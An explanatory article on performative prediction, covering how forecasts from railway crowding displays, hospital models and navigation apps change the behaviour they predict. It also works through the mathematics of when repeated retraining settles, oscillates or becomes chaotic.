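# Unintended side effects of automated control systems that act on predictions of human behaviour

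## How a system that predicts people also changes what they do

A predictive controller forecasts what people will do and uses the forecast to route, schedule, price or allocate, without a person approving each decision. Navigation apps do this with road traffic, charging schedulers with electric cars, and booking systems with clinic appointments. People can then react to what the system does. For example, when a navigation app predicts a jam and sends drivers down another road, it changes the traffic it forecast. Machine learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for predictions that change the outcomes they concern.

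These systems are often meant to change what people do. A side effect is a consequence of the controller's actions that its objective doesn't include. The objective is the quantity that the designers set the software to minimise or maximise, such as total travel time or the number of empty appointments. Anything they leave out of it has no influence on the software's choices, however much it matters to somebody.

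Side effects can build up through a feedback loop, in which the controller's action changes people's behaviour and that change alters the controller's later forecasts or actions. Matias and Wright (2022) stress in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* that such a loop changes the algorithm without further involvement from engineers. A system can therefore become very different from the one its designers tested.

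### A crowding forecast on a railway platform

An ordinary example is the system that the German railway company Deutsche Bahn uses to predict how full its trains will be. According to the company's *Forecasts*, a sensor measures how full a passing train is, and software predicts the load of each carriage at the next five stations from historical movement patterns, live occupancy and the dynamics of the individual line. Passengers on the platform see where to expect free seats. Dispatchers also see the predicted loads and can use them to manage junctions or add services. Shortly afterwards, the system compares each forecast with the measured load, and the company continuously trains and refines its models.

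This display is a borderline case under the definition above, although it contains the whole loop. Nobody approves each forecast before it appears, but the passenger still picks the carriage and a dispatcher still decides whether to run the extra train.

Suppose 100 people are waiting for a train, and out of habit 60 would board the first carriage and 40 the second. A model fitted to past data predicts this split, so the display marks the first carriage as crowded. Ten people respond by walking to the second carriage, and sensors count 50 boarders in each. The forecast was off by ten per carriage, although it correctly predicted what would have happened without the warning. If the company now refits the model to the new counts alone, the model predicts an even load, the warning disappears, and the ten may drift back to the first carriage. Whether the forecasts then settle or keep swinging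 depends largely on how strongly people react to them.

Field evidence suggests that some passengers react to information about crowding. Zhang, Jenelius and Kottenhoff (2017), in *Impact of real-time crowding information*, evaluated a six-day pilot at one Stockholm metro station, where a display and loudspeakers told passengers how crowded each car of the next train was. Using video, surveys and load data, they estimated that about 25% of passengers noticed the information, understood it and found it useful for their decisions. On trains that were already crowded on arrival, the share of passengers boarding the first car, which was the fullest, fell by 4.3 percentage points, and the share boarding the second car rose by 4.1.

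Walking to another car is a small inconvenience for a passenger, but taking another train can be a much larger one. In *Estimating Rail Commuter Preferences under Endogenous Crowding*, Fujishima and Matsumoto (2026) estimated that commuters on a line into central Tokyo consider each minute of arriving too early as bad as 0.39 minutes of travel, and each minute of arriving late as bad as 0.49. Each minute in a train at a crowding rate of 100% adds the equivalent of only 0.04 minutes of travel. On these figures, 40 minutes of such crowding is as bad as 1.6 extra minutes of travel, while arriving five minutes too early is as bad as 1.95, so a commuter whose crowded train arrives at the right time would not switch to an empty one that arrives five minutes earlier.

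The crowding estimate falls to zero under some assumptions about when commuters want to arrive. Work on Metro Vancouver suggests a much stronger aversion to crowding. In *The effect of crowding level information provision on the revealed route choice*, Kapatsila, Bahamonde-Birke and colleagues (2025) studied the choices of people using a navigation app that displays crowding, and found that they treated a minute in a full rapid transit vehicle like 2.23 minutes of ordinary travel. The two cities differ too much for an operator to rely on another city's estimate of the response.

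An operator can also account for people's response to a forecast when making it. *Predictive decision support platform and its application in crowding prediction* (Noursalehi, Koutsopoulos and Zhao, 2021) describes a platform that does this, and its case study suggests that the platform could leave fewer passengers without room to board.

### Forecasts that defeat or confirm themselves

A self-defeating forecast makes the predicted outcome less likely. Japan's motorway operators issue such forecasts on purpose. NEXCO East's *Traffic congestion forecast for Expressway during Golden Week [nationwide edition]* predicts 378 jams of more than 10 km over the spring holidays and asks drivers to change the day or time of their trips. If enough drivers comply, some of those jams will not form.

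This effect is hard to measure. NEXCO East's *Traffic congestion mitigation effect by providing traffic congestion prediction information*, which covers an earlier holiday season, reports that congestion fell and that about 40% of respondents on the company's information site said they used the forecasts to avoid jams. But visitors to a traffic information site are hardly typical drivers, and the company attributed part of the drop to a calendar that made it easy to take a long holiday.

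A forecast's accuracy is also harder to judge once people act on it. Before a trial on the Aqua-Line toll road, NEXCO East (2017) reported that its new AI forecast had missed 1% of jams of 10 km or more, against 6% for the older forecast calendar. The trial then paired the forecasts with coupons for use during the predicted jam, to spread the traffic. Drivers who take a coupon and set off later make the jam less likely, so a forecast that would have been correct can be counted as a false alarm.

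A self-confirming forecast produces the data or outcome that appears to prove it right. In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for the social version, in which a false belief prompts the behaviour that makes it true. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* discusses a modern case, software that predicts where crime will occur. A police department sends extra patrols to the predicted area, and the officers there record more crime than they otherwise would have, so the statistics match the prediction even if the underlying level of crime has not changed.

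That case depends on the distinction between changing the thing predicted and changing only how somebody measures it. The same article gives the example of a teacher who expects a pupil to do well. She may set harder exercises, from which the pupil learns more, or she may mark the pupil's essays more generously. Either way, the pupil gets a high mark and the prediction appears accurate. Better marking would correct the generous marks, but it would not change what the pupil learned from the harder exercises.

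When people act on a model's predictions, its accuracy is a poor guide to whether it helps. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on performative prediction, contrasts two hospital models. One estimates which patients are likely to return soon after discharge. Staff give those patients extra care, which keeps some of them well, so the predictions for them turn out to be wrong. The other estimates which patients are likely to die. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of the estimate, the patient's death makes the model look accurate, and there is no record of what treatment would have achieved.

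### Where a loop can close

An investigator who knows where the feedback loop is can tell which data to distrust. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) give the most systematic account of these loops in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, and checked their scheme against 24 papers on automated decisions. They begin with a system that has no loop. A person with real traits θ enters the pool of people the system makes decisions about. The system observes some of that person's features x, and a model f uses them to make a prediction ŷ = f(x) of an outcome y. A rule turns the prediction into a decision d. Once the true outcome is known, the pair (x, y) may join the data for the next round of training.

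A feedback loop forms when the decision d changes something earlier in this sequence. The table lists the five places where this change can happen, according to Pagan and colleagues. The last column applies their categories to the railway.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example from Pagan and colleagues | A railway equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who remains in the pool | Non-native speakers give up a voice assistant that handles their accent badly | Riders abandon a trip planner that serves them poorly, and their searches vanish from its data |
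| Individual | The person's real traits | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinion | A commuter tries an earlier train and comes to prefer it |
| Feature | The recorded description of the person | A borrower repays a loan and gains a better credit score | The planner lists quiet trains first, so a rider's history shows more clicks on quiet trains |
| Outcome | The event that the model predicts | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Passengers avoid the carriage marked as crowded |
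| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender sees repayment only from people who received a loan | Staff shut the station gates, and nobody records the trips people gave up |

Retraining a system does not by itself create a feedback loop. Pagan and colleagues treat a retrained system as an open system with a memory if every case enters the data regardless of what the system decided. Carriage sensors, for example, count passengers whatever the display shows, so there is no model loop. There is still an outcome loop, because the display changes how many passengers the sensors count in each carriage, and the company may later use those counts for training.

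The choice of data source also determines whose reactions a system records. Intelligent Transport's *RMV introduces passenger forecast software in Frankfurt* describes a forecast for the city's network that is based on trip-planner data and mobile ticket purchases and corrected with real passenger counts. A rider with a paper ticket and no app appears only in the counts. If app users respond to the forecasts and other riders do not, the trip-planner and ticket data overstate how readily the public as a whole will change its travel plans.

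Several feedback loops can run at once, and in some of them people act strategically. Pagan and colleagues call a loop "adversarial" when people act to get a better decision, as when a loan applicant opens several credit lines to improve a score without becoming more able to repay.

Pagan and colleagues advise against sorting feedback loops into positive and negative. Control engineers call a loop positive if it amplifies a disturbance and negative if it dampens it, while other writers use the same words for good and bad results. Pagan and colleagues instead ask whether the system converges, and whether the state it reaches is desirable. The answers varied across their simulations of a recommender system. In one, users who received no relevant recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who stayed, so one group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. In another, the system at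 first underestimated one group's interest, but new data on what its members clicked corrected the error. The researchers chose the behavioural rules in both simulations, so the results show what such loops can do but not how often they do it.

### Minutes, weeks and months

Loops also differ in speed. Routing systems, charging systems and metro operators can act within minutes. *Real-time Predictive Analytics for Improving Public Transportation Systems' Resilience* (2016) proposes that staff briefly close gates at stations up the line when busier stations are forecast to become crowded in the next 15 or 30 minutes. The Swiss Federal Railways update their *Occupancy Forecast JSON Dataset* (2024) daily. Retraining on accumulated data commonly takes days or weeks. Habits take months to change, because commuters may have to renegotiate working hours or school runs before they can switch trains.

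The fast reactions affect the slow ones, because each passenger who moves along the platform today slightly changes the data used to build next month's model. A short trial captures only the fast reactions. The Stockholm pilot measured how passengers behaved during six days with a new display, but not whether they would still look at it after half a year, or whether a forecast refitted to their new behaviour would still help them. Fybish and Susnjak likewise note that the effects of a feedback loop may become observable only after a model has been in use for some time.

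### Shared capacity and the people who pay for it

Most predictive controllers manage something that people share, such as road space, an electricity cable or a doctor's hours. One more car on the road lengthens the queue for those behind it, one more car charging leaves less capacity for the neighbours, and a patient who books the last free hour leaves none for the next caller. Economists call such an effect an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those whose decision caused it. In the Tokyo model, each commuter has little effect on crowding, but together their choices determine how crowded every train is.

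In *Crowding*, Gu, Tang and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of crowding on the Beijing subway. They used a fare discount for early travellers to infer that passengers would pay about 2 RMB per 40-minute ride to have one fewer passenger per square metre. A train with floor area A and c passengers per square metre carries cA people, and an additional rider raises the density by 1/A for each of them. If each would pay w to avoid one more passenger per square metre, the additional rider imposes a total cost of cA × w × 1/A, which equals cw. With w at 2 RMB and c at 3.4, one trip imposes about 7 RMB of discomfort on other passengers. Elsewhere in the same draft, Gu and colleagues give a figure of about 10 RMB, so the exact size is unsettled, but both values exceed the average fare of about 5 RMB.

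Externalities and side effects overlap but are not the same. When a controller minimises total crowding, the discomfort passengers cause one another is an externality but not a side effect, because reducing it is part of the objective. If a commuter follows the app's advice and reaches work 20 minutes early, the inconvenience is a side effect if the objective ignores it, but not an externality, because it affects nobody else.

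These systems affect three parties. The operator chooses the objective and usually receives the savings. The people served use the system and feel its decisions directly. Third parties never used it and may not know it exists. In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) similarly distinguish internal stakeholders, who take part in the optimisation, from external ones, whose costs and benefits the objective function leaves out. They add that an organisation can also fail its internal stakeholders by leaving their interests out of the calculation.

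Interests conflict within each party as well as between them. When staff close gates at stations earlier on the line, passengers there wait so that passengers at a busier station have room. In simulations by Gu and colleagues, a crowding charge of 5.5 RMB raised overall welfare, but it cut ridership by 28% and hurt low-income passengers most. A cap on passenger numbers made low-income passengers slightly better off and richer ones much worse off. It also shifted more of the burden onto surface roads, where the subway's smartcard records do not capture the delays to motorists.

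## When repeated forecasting settles and when it does not

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast an economy. According to *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), he reasoned that once somebody with authority and reach publishes a forecast, people act on it and change the outcome. He thought this invalidated economic forecasts and set predictions about society apart from predictions about nature.

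In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, replied that a published forecast can come true even though people react to it. Suppose the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, like the share of a carriage's seats that passengers take. A response function R gives the outcome R(ŷ) when the operator publishes the forecast ŷ, so the forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. The outcome cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. If R is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly, then R(ŷ) must equal ŷ for at least one forecast from 0 to 1.

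This proves that a correct forecast exists, but doesn't show how to find it. Operators rarely know R, so they publish a forecast, see what people do and adjust the next one. This process may or may not lead to the correct forecast.

### What retraining aims at

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field and shares its main title with the later survey, studied this process for machine learning models. They describe a model by its parameters θ. A distribution map D states how people respond: D(θ) is the distribution of the data that people generate once the model with parameters θ is in use. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model fits a data point z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

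PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice in this formula because a new model changes both the predictions and the data the operator judges them on. Ordinary machine learning treats the data as fixed.

In practice, operators usually deal with changing data by retraining. While model θₜ is in use they collect new data, and then they choose the model that would have fitted those data best:

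θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θₜ).

A stable point is a model that stays the same when operators fit it again to the data it has produced, so they can check for stability by refitting. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking for the optimum is much harder, because it requires knowing how people would have responded to every other model.

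### The convergence condition

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point, whatever the starting model, if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε measures how strongly people respond. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε, measured by the "earth mover's distance". This is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

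The other two symbols describe the loss. Strong convexity γ is its minimum curvature, or how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the best fit. Smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change.

The proof compares two models. People's responses to them produce data that differ by at most ε times the distance between the models, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ times that distance. Since the loss has curvature of at least γ, the best fits to the two sets of data are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the original models. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable point.

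The factor also determines how long the forecasts take to settle. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the initial error about a thousandfold. With a factor of 0.9, the same reduction takes 66 rounds, so an operator that retrains weekly would need more than a year.

Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing, even when people hardly react. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome y that equals εθ. The loss is a straight line in θ, so the best fit is always at one end of the range. If the current θ is positive, retraining selects −1, then 1, and keeps alternating forever, however small ε is.

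### A crowding example

Suppose a railway operator displays a forecast θ of how many passengers will board the first carriage of a regular train, and the average number who then board is a + bθ. The constant a is the average when the forecast is zero, and b is the change in the average for each additional passenger forecast. The forecast is self-confirming if b is positive and at least partly self-defeating if b is negative.

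The operator uses the loss ½(y − θ)², half the squared difference between the number who board, y, and the forecast. The forecast with the lowest average loss on a given set of counts is their mean, so retraining gives

θₜ₊₁ = a + bθₜ.

The table shows two versions of the example, both starting from a forecast of 90. In the mild version, a = 90 and b = −0.5, so adding two passengers to the forecast deters one person. In the strong version, a = 132 and b = −1.2, so adding ten passengers to the forecast deters twelve people.

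| Round | Mild response: forecast | Average boarding | Strong response: forecast | Average boarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 45 | 90 | 24 |
| 2 | 45 | 67.5 | 24 | 103.2 |
| 3 | 67.5 | 56.25 | 103.2 | 8.16 |
| 4 | 56.25 | 61.88 | 8.16 | 122.21 |

The forecasts settle at 60 with the mild response but swing further and further with the strong one. The stable point is 60 in both versions, because it solves θ = a + bθ, which gives θ = a/(1 − b). Even with the strong response, an operator that happened to publish 60 would be right from the first day. Continuity guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but retraining reaches it only if people's response is weak enough.

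Each round of retraining multiplies the gap from the stable point by b, so retraining converges when |b| is below 1. From a starting gap of 30, b = −0.5 gives gaps of −15, 7.5 and −3.75, while b = −1.2 gives −36, 43.2 and −51.84.

The general theorem gives the same condition. The slope of the loss ½(y − θ)² is θ − y, which changes by one unit when either y or θ does, so β = 1. The curvature is also 1, so γ = 1. If the forecast shifts the whole distribution of boarding numbers without changing its spread, one more passenger in the forecast moves the distribution by |b|, so ε = |b|. The condition ε < γ/β becomes |b| < 1.

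Real forecasts cannot diverge without limit. In the strong version, the fifth forecast is about 122, and the formula then predicts a negative number of passengers. If the passenger count is instead not allowed to fall below zero, the forecasts eventually alternate between 0 and 132. An operator would see a display that is badly wrong every time, and a carriage packed in one period and empty in the next.

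Even when the forecasts converge, the errors made before then affect passengers. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider retraining practical only if the operator can easily simulate people's responses, because otherwise each round requires deploying a model and waiting for the public to react.

### Slower updates and penalties

An operator facing the strong response can still reach 60 if it corrects its forecast more cautiously, for example by moving only halfway from the old forecast to the newly observed average. Starting at 90, it observes 24 and publishes 57. Passengers respond with an average of 63.6, so the next forecast is 60.3, and the one after that is 59.97. Each update now multiplies the forecast's deviation from 60 by −0.1 instead of −1.2.

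Smaller steps work here because a higher forecast leads fewer people to come. If b is above 1, raising the forecast by one person draws more than one extra person, so repeated forecasts move further and further from a stable value. Smaller steps slow this but don't stop it.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studied a different remedy, which also works for a strong self-confirming response. The operator adds a penalty δθ² to the squared error (y − θ)², which pulls each forecast towards zero. The update becomes (a + bθₜ)/(1 + δ), which converges when |b| < 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes the forecasts settle for any linear response of this kind.

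But the penalty makes the forecasts less accurate. In the strong version with δ = 0.5, they settle at about 49 passengers, while an average of 73 board. Hardt notes that the settled forecasts still contain the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. The display still ranks the carriages correctly if passengers respond equally strongly to the forecasts for every carriage, because the penalised forecasts are then in the right proportions. If the response differs between carriages, the ranking can also be wrong.

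The same paper shows that three successive forecasts are enough to calculate the response, provided it is exactly linear and doesn't change. From 90, 24 and 103.2, the operator can work out that b is −1.2 and go straight to a forecast of 60. Real counts are noisy, so the response is considerably harder to estimate.

### A stable forecast need not be the best one

The calculation so far has ignored how much boarding numbers vary from day to day. Suppose that in the mild version their variance is 9θ, so that boarding becomes more erratic as the forecast rises. The average loss is half the sum of the squared error of the mean and the variance:

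PR(θ) = ½[(90 − 1.5θ)² + 9θ].

Setting the derivative 2.25θ − 130.5 to zero gives θ = 58, where the loss is 265.5, compared with 270 at the stable point of 60. The operator does slightly better by publishing 58, even though this forecast is too low and leads to an average of 61 passengers. Boarding numbers are easier to predict when the forecast is 58, which more than offsets the small error in the mean.

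Retraining would move the forecast from 58 back to 60. The new data have a mean of 61, so the next forecast is 61, the one after that is 59.5, and the sequence returns to 60. This happens because retraining selects the forecast that best fits the existing data, without accounting for how that forecast will change the variance.

Passengers may prefer the stable forecast because it is correct on average. The "optimum" is optimal only by the measure of the operator's loss, which covers prediction error and leaves out the inconvenience of a misleading display. A forecaster can also reduce its loss by making people more predictable, which gives it an incentive to steer them.

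Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example with the opposite sign, in which a model predicts the flip of a biased coin whose bias grows with the forecast. The stable model has a slope of μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one a slope of μ/(1 − 2ε), where μ is the coin's original bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's effect on it. With μ and ε both at 0.2, the stable model predicts heads with a probability of 75% and is right. The optimal model predicts 83%, but that forecast raises the true probability to only about 77%. The overestimate still reduces the model's expected error, because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

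The stable and optimal models are close when people respond weakly to predictions. Perdomo and colleagues proved that they differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data. Kehrenberg and colleagues warn that the two models can be far apart even for simple distribution maps, and that retraining is then a poor way to achieve a low loss.

### When the response jumps

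Many real systems act on a threshold. For example, a display may show a red symbol only when a carriage is forecast to be at least half full. In an extreme version, everybody avoids the carriage when the symbol appears, so the outcome is 0, and everybody crowds in when it doesn't, so the outcome is 1. No forecast comes true, because the response is no longer continuous, and retraining on the latest data makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 without end. Perdomo and colleagues use the same mathematical example.

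Jumps of this kind occur in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools in Wisconsin, where pupils received help if their predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff. Pupils' actual chance of graduating jumped at the cutoff.

Even where the response is smooth, finding a single stable model can be very hard once εβ/γ exceeds 1. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that the general problem is "PPAD-hard", which means computer scientists know no fast method for solving it.

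An operator can reach a stable outcome by choosing at random among several models. A theorem shows this for any learning method with "no regret", meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If the operator picks at random from the models that such a method has produced, the mixture becomes stable as the number of rounds grows, however people respond.

Training on all past data, instead of only the latest round, can make forecasts settle while behaviour keeps oscillating. In the threshold example, suppose an operator starts with a forecast of 1 and then always publishes the average of all past outcomes. The forecasts are 1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, approaching ½. The outcomes still alternate between 0 and 1, so the forecast is right on average but the carriage is always either empty or full. The theory counts this model as stable because it defines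 stability by the forecasts.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) returned to Morgenstern's question and proved that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data. He also showed that such predictions are often undesirable. The half-full forecast illustrates both results, since it matches the long-run average but is useless to a passenger waiting for the next train.

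### Reactions that take time

The basic theory assumes that people respond fully to each model before the operator collects the next data, and that earlier models do not affect their response. Kehrenberg and colleagues examine this assumption and suggest that drivers may adapt to new route recommendations within hours, whereas loan applicants may take years to learn how a bank's model works.

Brown and co-authors modelled gradual adaptation by replacing the distribution map with a "transition map", which makes the new data depend on both the current model and the previous data. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a simple version in which a fixed share of people keep their old behaviour each round while the rest respond to the new model. Retraining still converges if the new data's combined sensitivity to the model and the previous data is small enough.

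Forecasts can settle when passengers react slowly. If half the passengers in the strong version keep their old habits in each round, and average boarding starts at 90, the forecasts run 90, 57, 60.3, as they did when the operator moved its forecast halfway. However, an operator that measures the response after one round sees only half of the eventual change.

People may also respond to a model's predictions rather than its parameters. Passengers, for example, see the forecast on the display, not the thousands of numbers inside the model that produced it. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore lets the distribution depend on the model's predictions, so that two models with identical outputs produce identical responses. According to the paper, this makes the convexity condition much easier for neural networks to meet.

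### Changing conditions and limited data

Response patterns also change for reasons unrelated to the forecast, such as a new timetable or a school holiday. Hardt proved that if the response stays below the critical strength throughout, the starting point gradually loses its influence on the forecasts as the model is retrained, even when conditions never settle. If conditions keep changing, there may be no single stable point, but if they repeat in a cycle, the forecasts approach a cycle as well.

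Forecasts in such a cycle can be very inaccurate. Suppose b is −0.5 and a alternates between 90 in quiet weeks and 120 in busy ones. If the operator refits its forecast each week to the previous week's counts, it ends up predicting 100 passengers in quiet weeks, when 40 board, and 40 in busy weeks, when 100 board. The correct forecasts would be 60 and 80. The operator could fix the problem by giving the model the type of week as an input, but only after noticing the pattern.

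Small samples also make forecasts move. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) treats each retraining step as the ideal step plus a sampling error. Its method discards the early forecasts, which are still approaching the stable point, and averages the later ones to reduce the noise. In the mild crowding example with a variance of 9θ, if an operator retrained on 30 trains at a time, its forecast would vary around 60 with a standard deviation of about 4.9 passengers, more than twice the gap between the stable point and the optimum.

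How these theorems apply to a particular system depends on how strongly people respond to its predictions, and there is little evidence about that. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a real distribution map by deploying a series of models and collecting the resulting data. Most experiments in the field take an existing dataset and add an invented rule for how people respond.

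### Several predictors, one population

When commuters consult several trip planners, each planner's data reflect the influence of the others. Suppose two planners forecast passenger numbers for the same carriage, and b is −0.6 for each. If only one planner updated its forecast, that forecast would settle. If both refit to the same passenger counts, they publish the same number from the second round onwards, and their combined effect is −1.2. The forecasts then diverge, as in the earlier case of a strong response.

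Under suitable conditions, repeated retraining settles even with several predictors. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) builds on a theorem that their models converge to a unique stable equilibrium, where refitting changes none of them. The theorem requires smooth and strongly convex losses, and responses to the predictions that are weak enough in combination. With only one predictor, its conditions reduce to those of Perdomo and colleagues.

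In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) studied what happens as predictors' collective influence grows. In their model, n predictors forecast the same outcome from the same features. Predictor i has influence λᵢ, and the collective influence L is the sum of all the λᵢ. The outcome falls as the influence-weighted forecasts rise, as when warnings of crowding keep people away. Every round, each predictor adjusts its feature weights by a small step, whose size depends on a learning rate η, instead of refitting completely.

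Piliouras and Yu proved that, for a given L and under some technical conditions, the predictors converge if their learning rates are small enough. They converge to a point that is both stable and optimal, because stable and optimal points coincide in this model. But Piliouras and Yu also proved that, for any fixed learning rate shared by all the predictors, the system becomes chaotic once L is large enough. This result covers models with two features, and it also applies to a single predictor with enough influence.

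The proof follows predictors that start with identical models. Their behaviour then reduces to a single number p, the weight on the first feature:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ / (pₜ + (1 − pₜ) exp(α(pₜ − p\*))).

Here p\* is the stable point, and α grows with both the learning rate and the collective influence. In the paper's simulations, p\* is 0.7 and α is 20η(1 + L). Close to the stable point, each round multiplies the error by 1 − αp\*(1 − p\*), which equals 1 − 0.21α, so the predictors return to the stable point only if α is below about 9.5. At a learning rate of 0.05, the collective influence must be below about 8.5. If the predictors all follow the same rule and each has an influence of 1, they settle only if there are eight or fewer of them.

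At L = 14 and the same learning rate, the simulated weights and the prediction error both moved irregularly. They continued to do so when the predictors used noisy samples.

"Chaos", as the mathematicians Li and Yorke defined it, means that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. The theorem doesn't establish what share of all possible starting points belong to this set. The simulations began at an ordinary value, 0.2, which suggests that the problem is not confined to unusual starting points.

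Farina and Perdomo's theorem also extends to several predictors. It is consistent with these results on chaos because it concerns a random mixture of all the models used over time, not the path from one round to the next. As in the threshold example, the long-run average can be good despite large swings along the way.

An operator's main difficulty is that its safe learning rate depends on everyone else's influence, which it may be unable to observe. In this model, adding predictors is dangerous only if each one adds to the collective influence. A new trip planner that attracts people who previously ignored forecasts raises L, while one that takes users from its competitors may leave L unchanged.

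## Navigation apps: delayed information, oscillation and side streets

A navigation app predicts how long each possible route will take and usually recommends the quickest. Phones running the app report their positions, and software matches these to roads and calculates how fast the traffic is moving. The software combines these speeds with records of past traffic to predict the travel time for each stretch of road.

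Navigation providers reveal little about their algorithms. *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) lists what is known about several of them. For example, Bing Maps minimises travel time using current traffic, while Mapbox minimises the probability of slowdowns using current and historical traffic.

*Three Pillars Towards Next-Generation Routing System* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the general method for choosing a route. The road network is represented as a graph, in which intersections are points and roads are the links between them. To predict the time for a trip, the app adds up the predicted time for each road at the moment the car is due to reach it. If a driver leaves at 8:00 and is due to reach a bridge at 8:20, it uses the forecast for the bridge at 8:20. A search algorithm then finds the route with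 the lowest total time.

According to Li and colleagues, current systems forecast traffic and choose routes separately. The forecast depends on past traffic but not on the routes the app is about to recommend. If thousands of drivers request the same trip at about the same time, the app may therefore send each of them on the route that would have been fastest without the others.

### The fastest route for each driver can slow everyone down

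This kind of routing would be inefficient even with a perfect forecast. In the standard example, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, drivers choose between a wide road that always takes one hour and a narrow road that takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it.

The narrow road never takes more than an hour, so an app that sends each driver on the fastest route keeps sending drivers there until all of them are on it and the trip takes an hour. Traffic researchers call this a user equilibrium, or Wardrop equilibrium. It means no driver can shorten their own trip by being the only one to switch routes.

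If a share x takes the narrow road instead, the average travel time is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x².

The average travel time is lowest at x = ½, where it is ¾ of an hour. That split is the system optimum, the allocation with the lowest total travel time for all drivers. An additional driver on the narrow road spends x hours there and delays the others by a combined x hours, which adds 2x hours to the total. The app compares only the driver's own x hours with the one hour on the wide road.

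The ratio between the two results, here 4/3, is called the "price of anarchy". *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) defines it as total travel time at the equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total.

In performative prediction terms, the user equilibrium is a stable point. An app that forecasts one hour on both roads is right, but its accuracy does not show that a different split of drivers would save 15 minutes per driver.

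At the system optimum, half the drivers take an hour and the other half take 30 minutes. Nobody is worse off than at the user equilibrium, but anyone on the wide road could halve their trip by ignoring the app. An app could rotate the slow route among its users, so that each averages 45 minutes, but it would have to persuade them to take it when their turn came. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that commercial services optimise each request individually because they cannot enforce or predict compliance.

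### How old information makes the roads fill in turn

Traffic may never settle into the user equilibrium. Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, studied what happens when drivers choose routes using old travel times. Travel times can be out of date because measuring and updating them takes time, or because drivers reach the road long after choosing it.

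Their basic model has two identical roads. The number of cars N on a road changes by the inflow minus the outflow:

dN/dt = inflow − N/t(N), where t(N) = (eᴺ − 1)/N.

Here N is relative to a reference capacity, and t(N) is the travel time as a multiple of the time the empty road takes. As cars accumulate, the outflow N/t(N) rises and then falls, because crowding slows everyone down. It peaks at about 0.65, so the two roads together can carry a steady inflow of up to about 1.3.

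Drivers prefer the road that the app shows as faster, but not all of them choose it. The share that takes road 1 is

e^(−t₁) / (e^(−t₁) + e^(−t₂)),

where t₁ and t₂ are the displayed travel times. If road 1 appears slower by one unit of time, 27% of drivers still choose it. The displayed times describe the traffic as it was a time T earlier.

Suppose road 1 starts with slightly more cars than road 2. The app shows road 1 as slower, so most new drivers take road 2. Soon the two roads are equally full, but the app still shows the earlier imbalance, and road 2 continues to fill. By the time the display catches up, road 2 is clearly busier, and drivers start taking road 1. The display is late again, so road 1 also gets too many cars.

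With a short delay, each overshoot is smaller than the last, and traffic settles at an even split. If the delay exceeds a critical value, each overshoot is larger than the last. With a total inflow of 1.1, for example, each road should settle at an N of 0.884. But if N on one road exceeds about 2.55, cars leave that road more slowly than they would arrive under an even split, and it jams. Nearly all new drivers then choose the other road, until it jams as well.

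### When the swings grow

The critical delay follows from the equations. For a small difference D between the numbers of cars on the two roads, they reduce to

dD/dt = −c D(t) − k D(t − T).

The clearing rate c is the slope of the outflow at the resting point, and it measures how quickly the fuller road loses its extra cars. The rerouting strength k measures how strongly drivers react to the imbalance they see. It equals half the total inflow times the rate at which travel time rises with N.

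If k is below c, the swings die out however old the information is. If k is above c, they grow once the delay exceeds

arccos(−c/k) / √(k² − c²).

At a total inflow of 1.1, c is about 0.31 and k is about 0.51, which gives a critical delay of about 5.5. This agrees with Krall and colleagues, who calculated that at a delay of 5 the swings start to grow at an inflow of 1.115.

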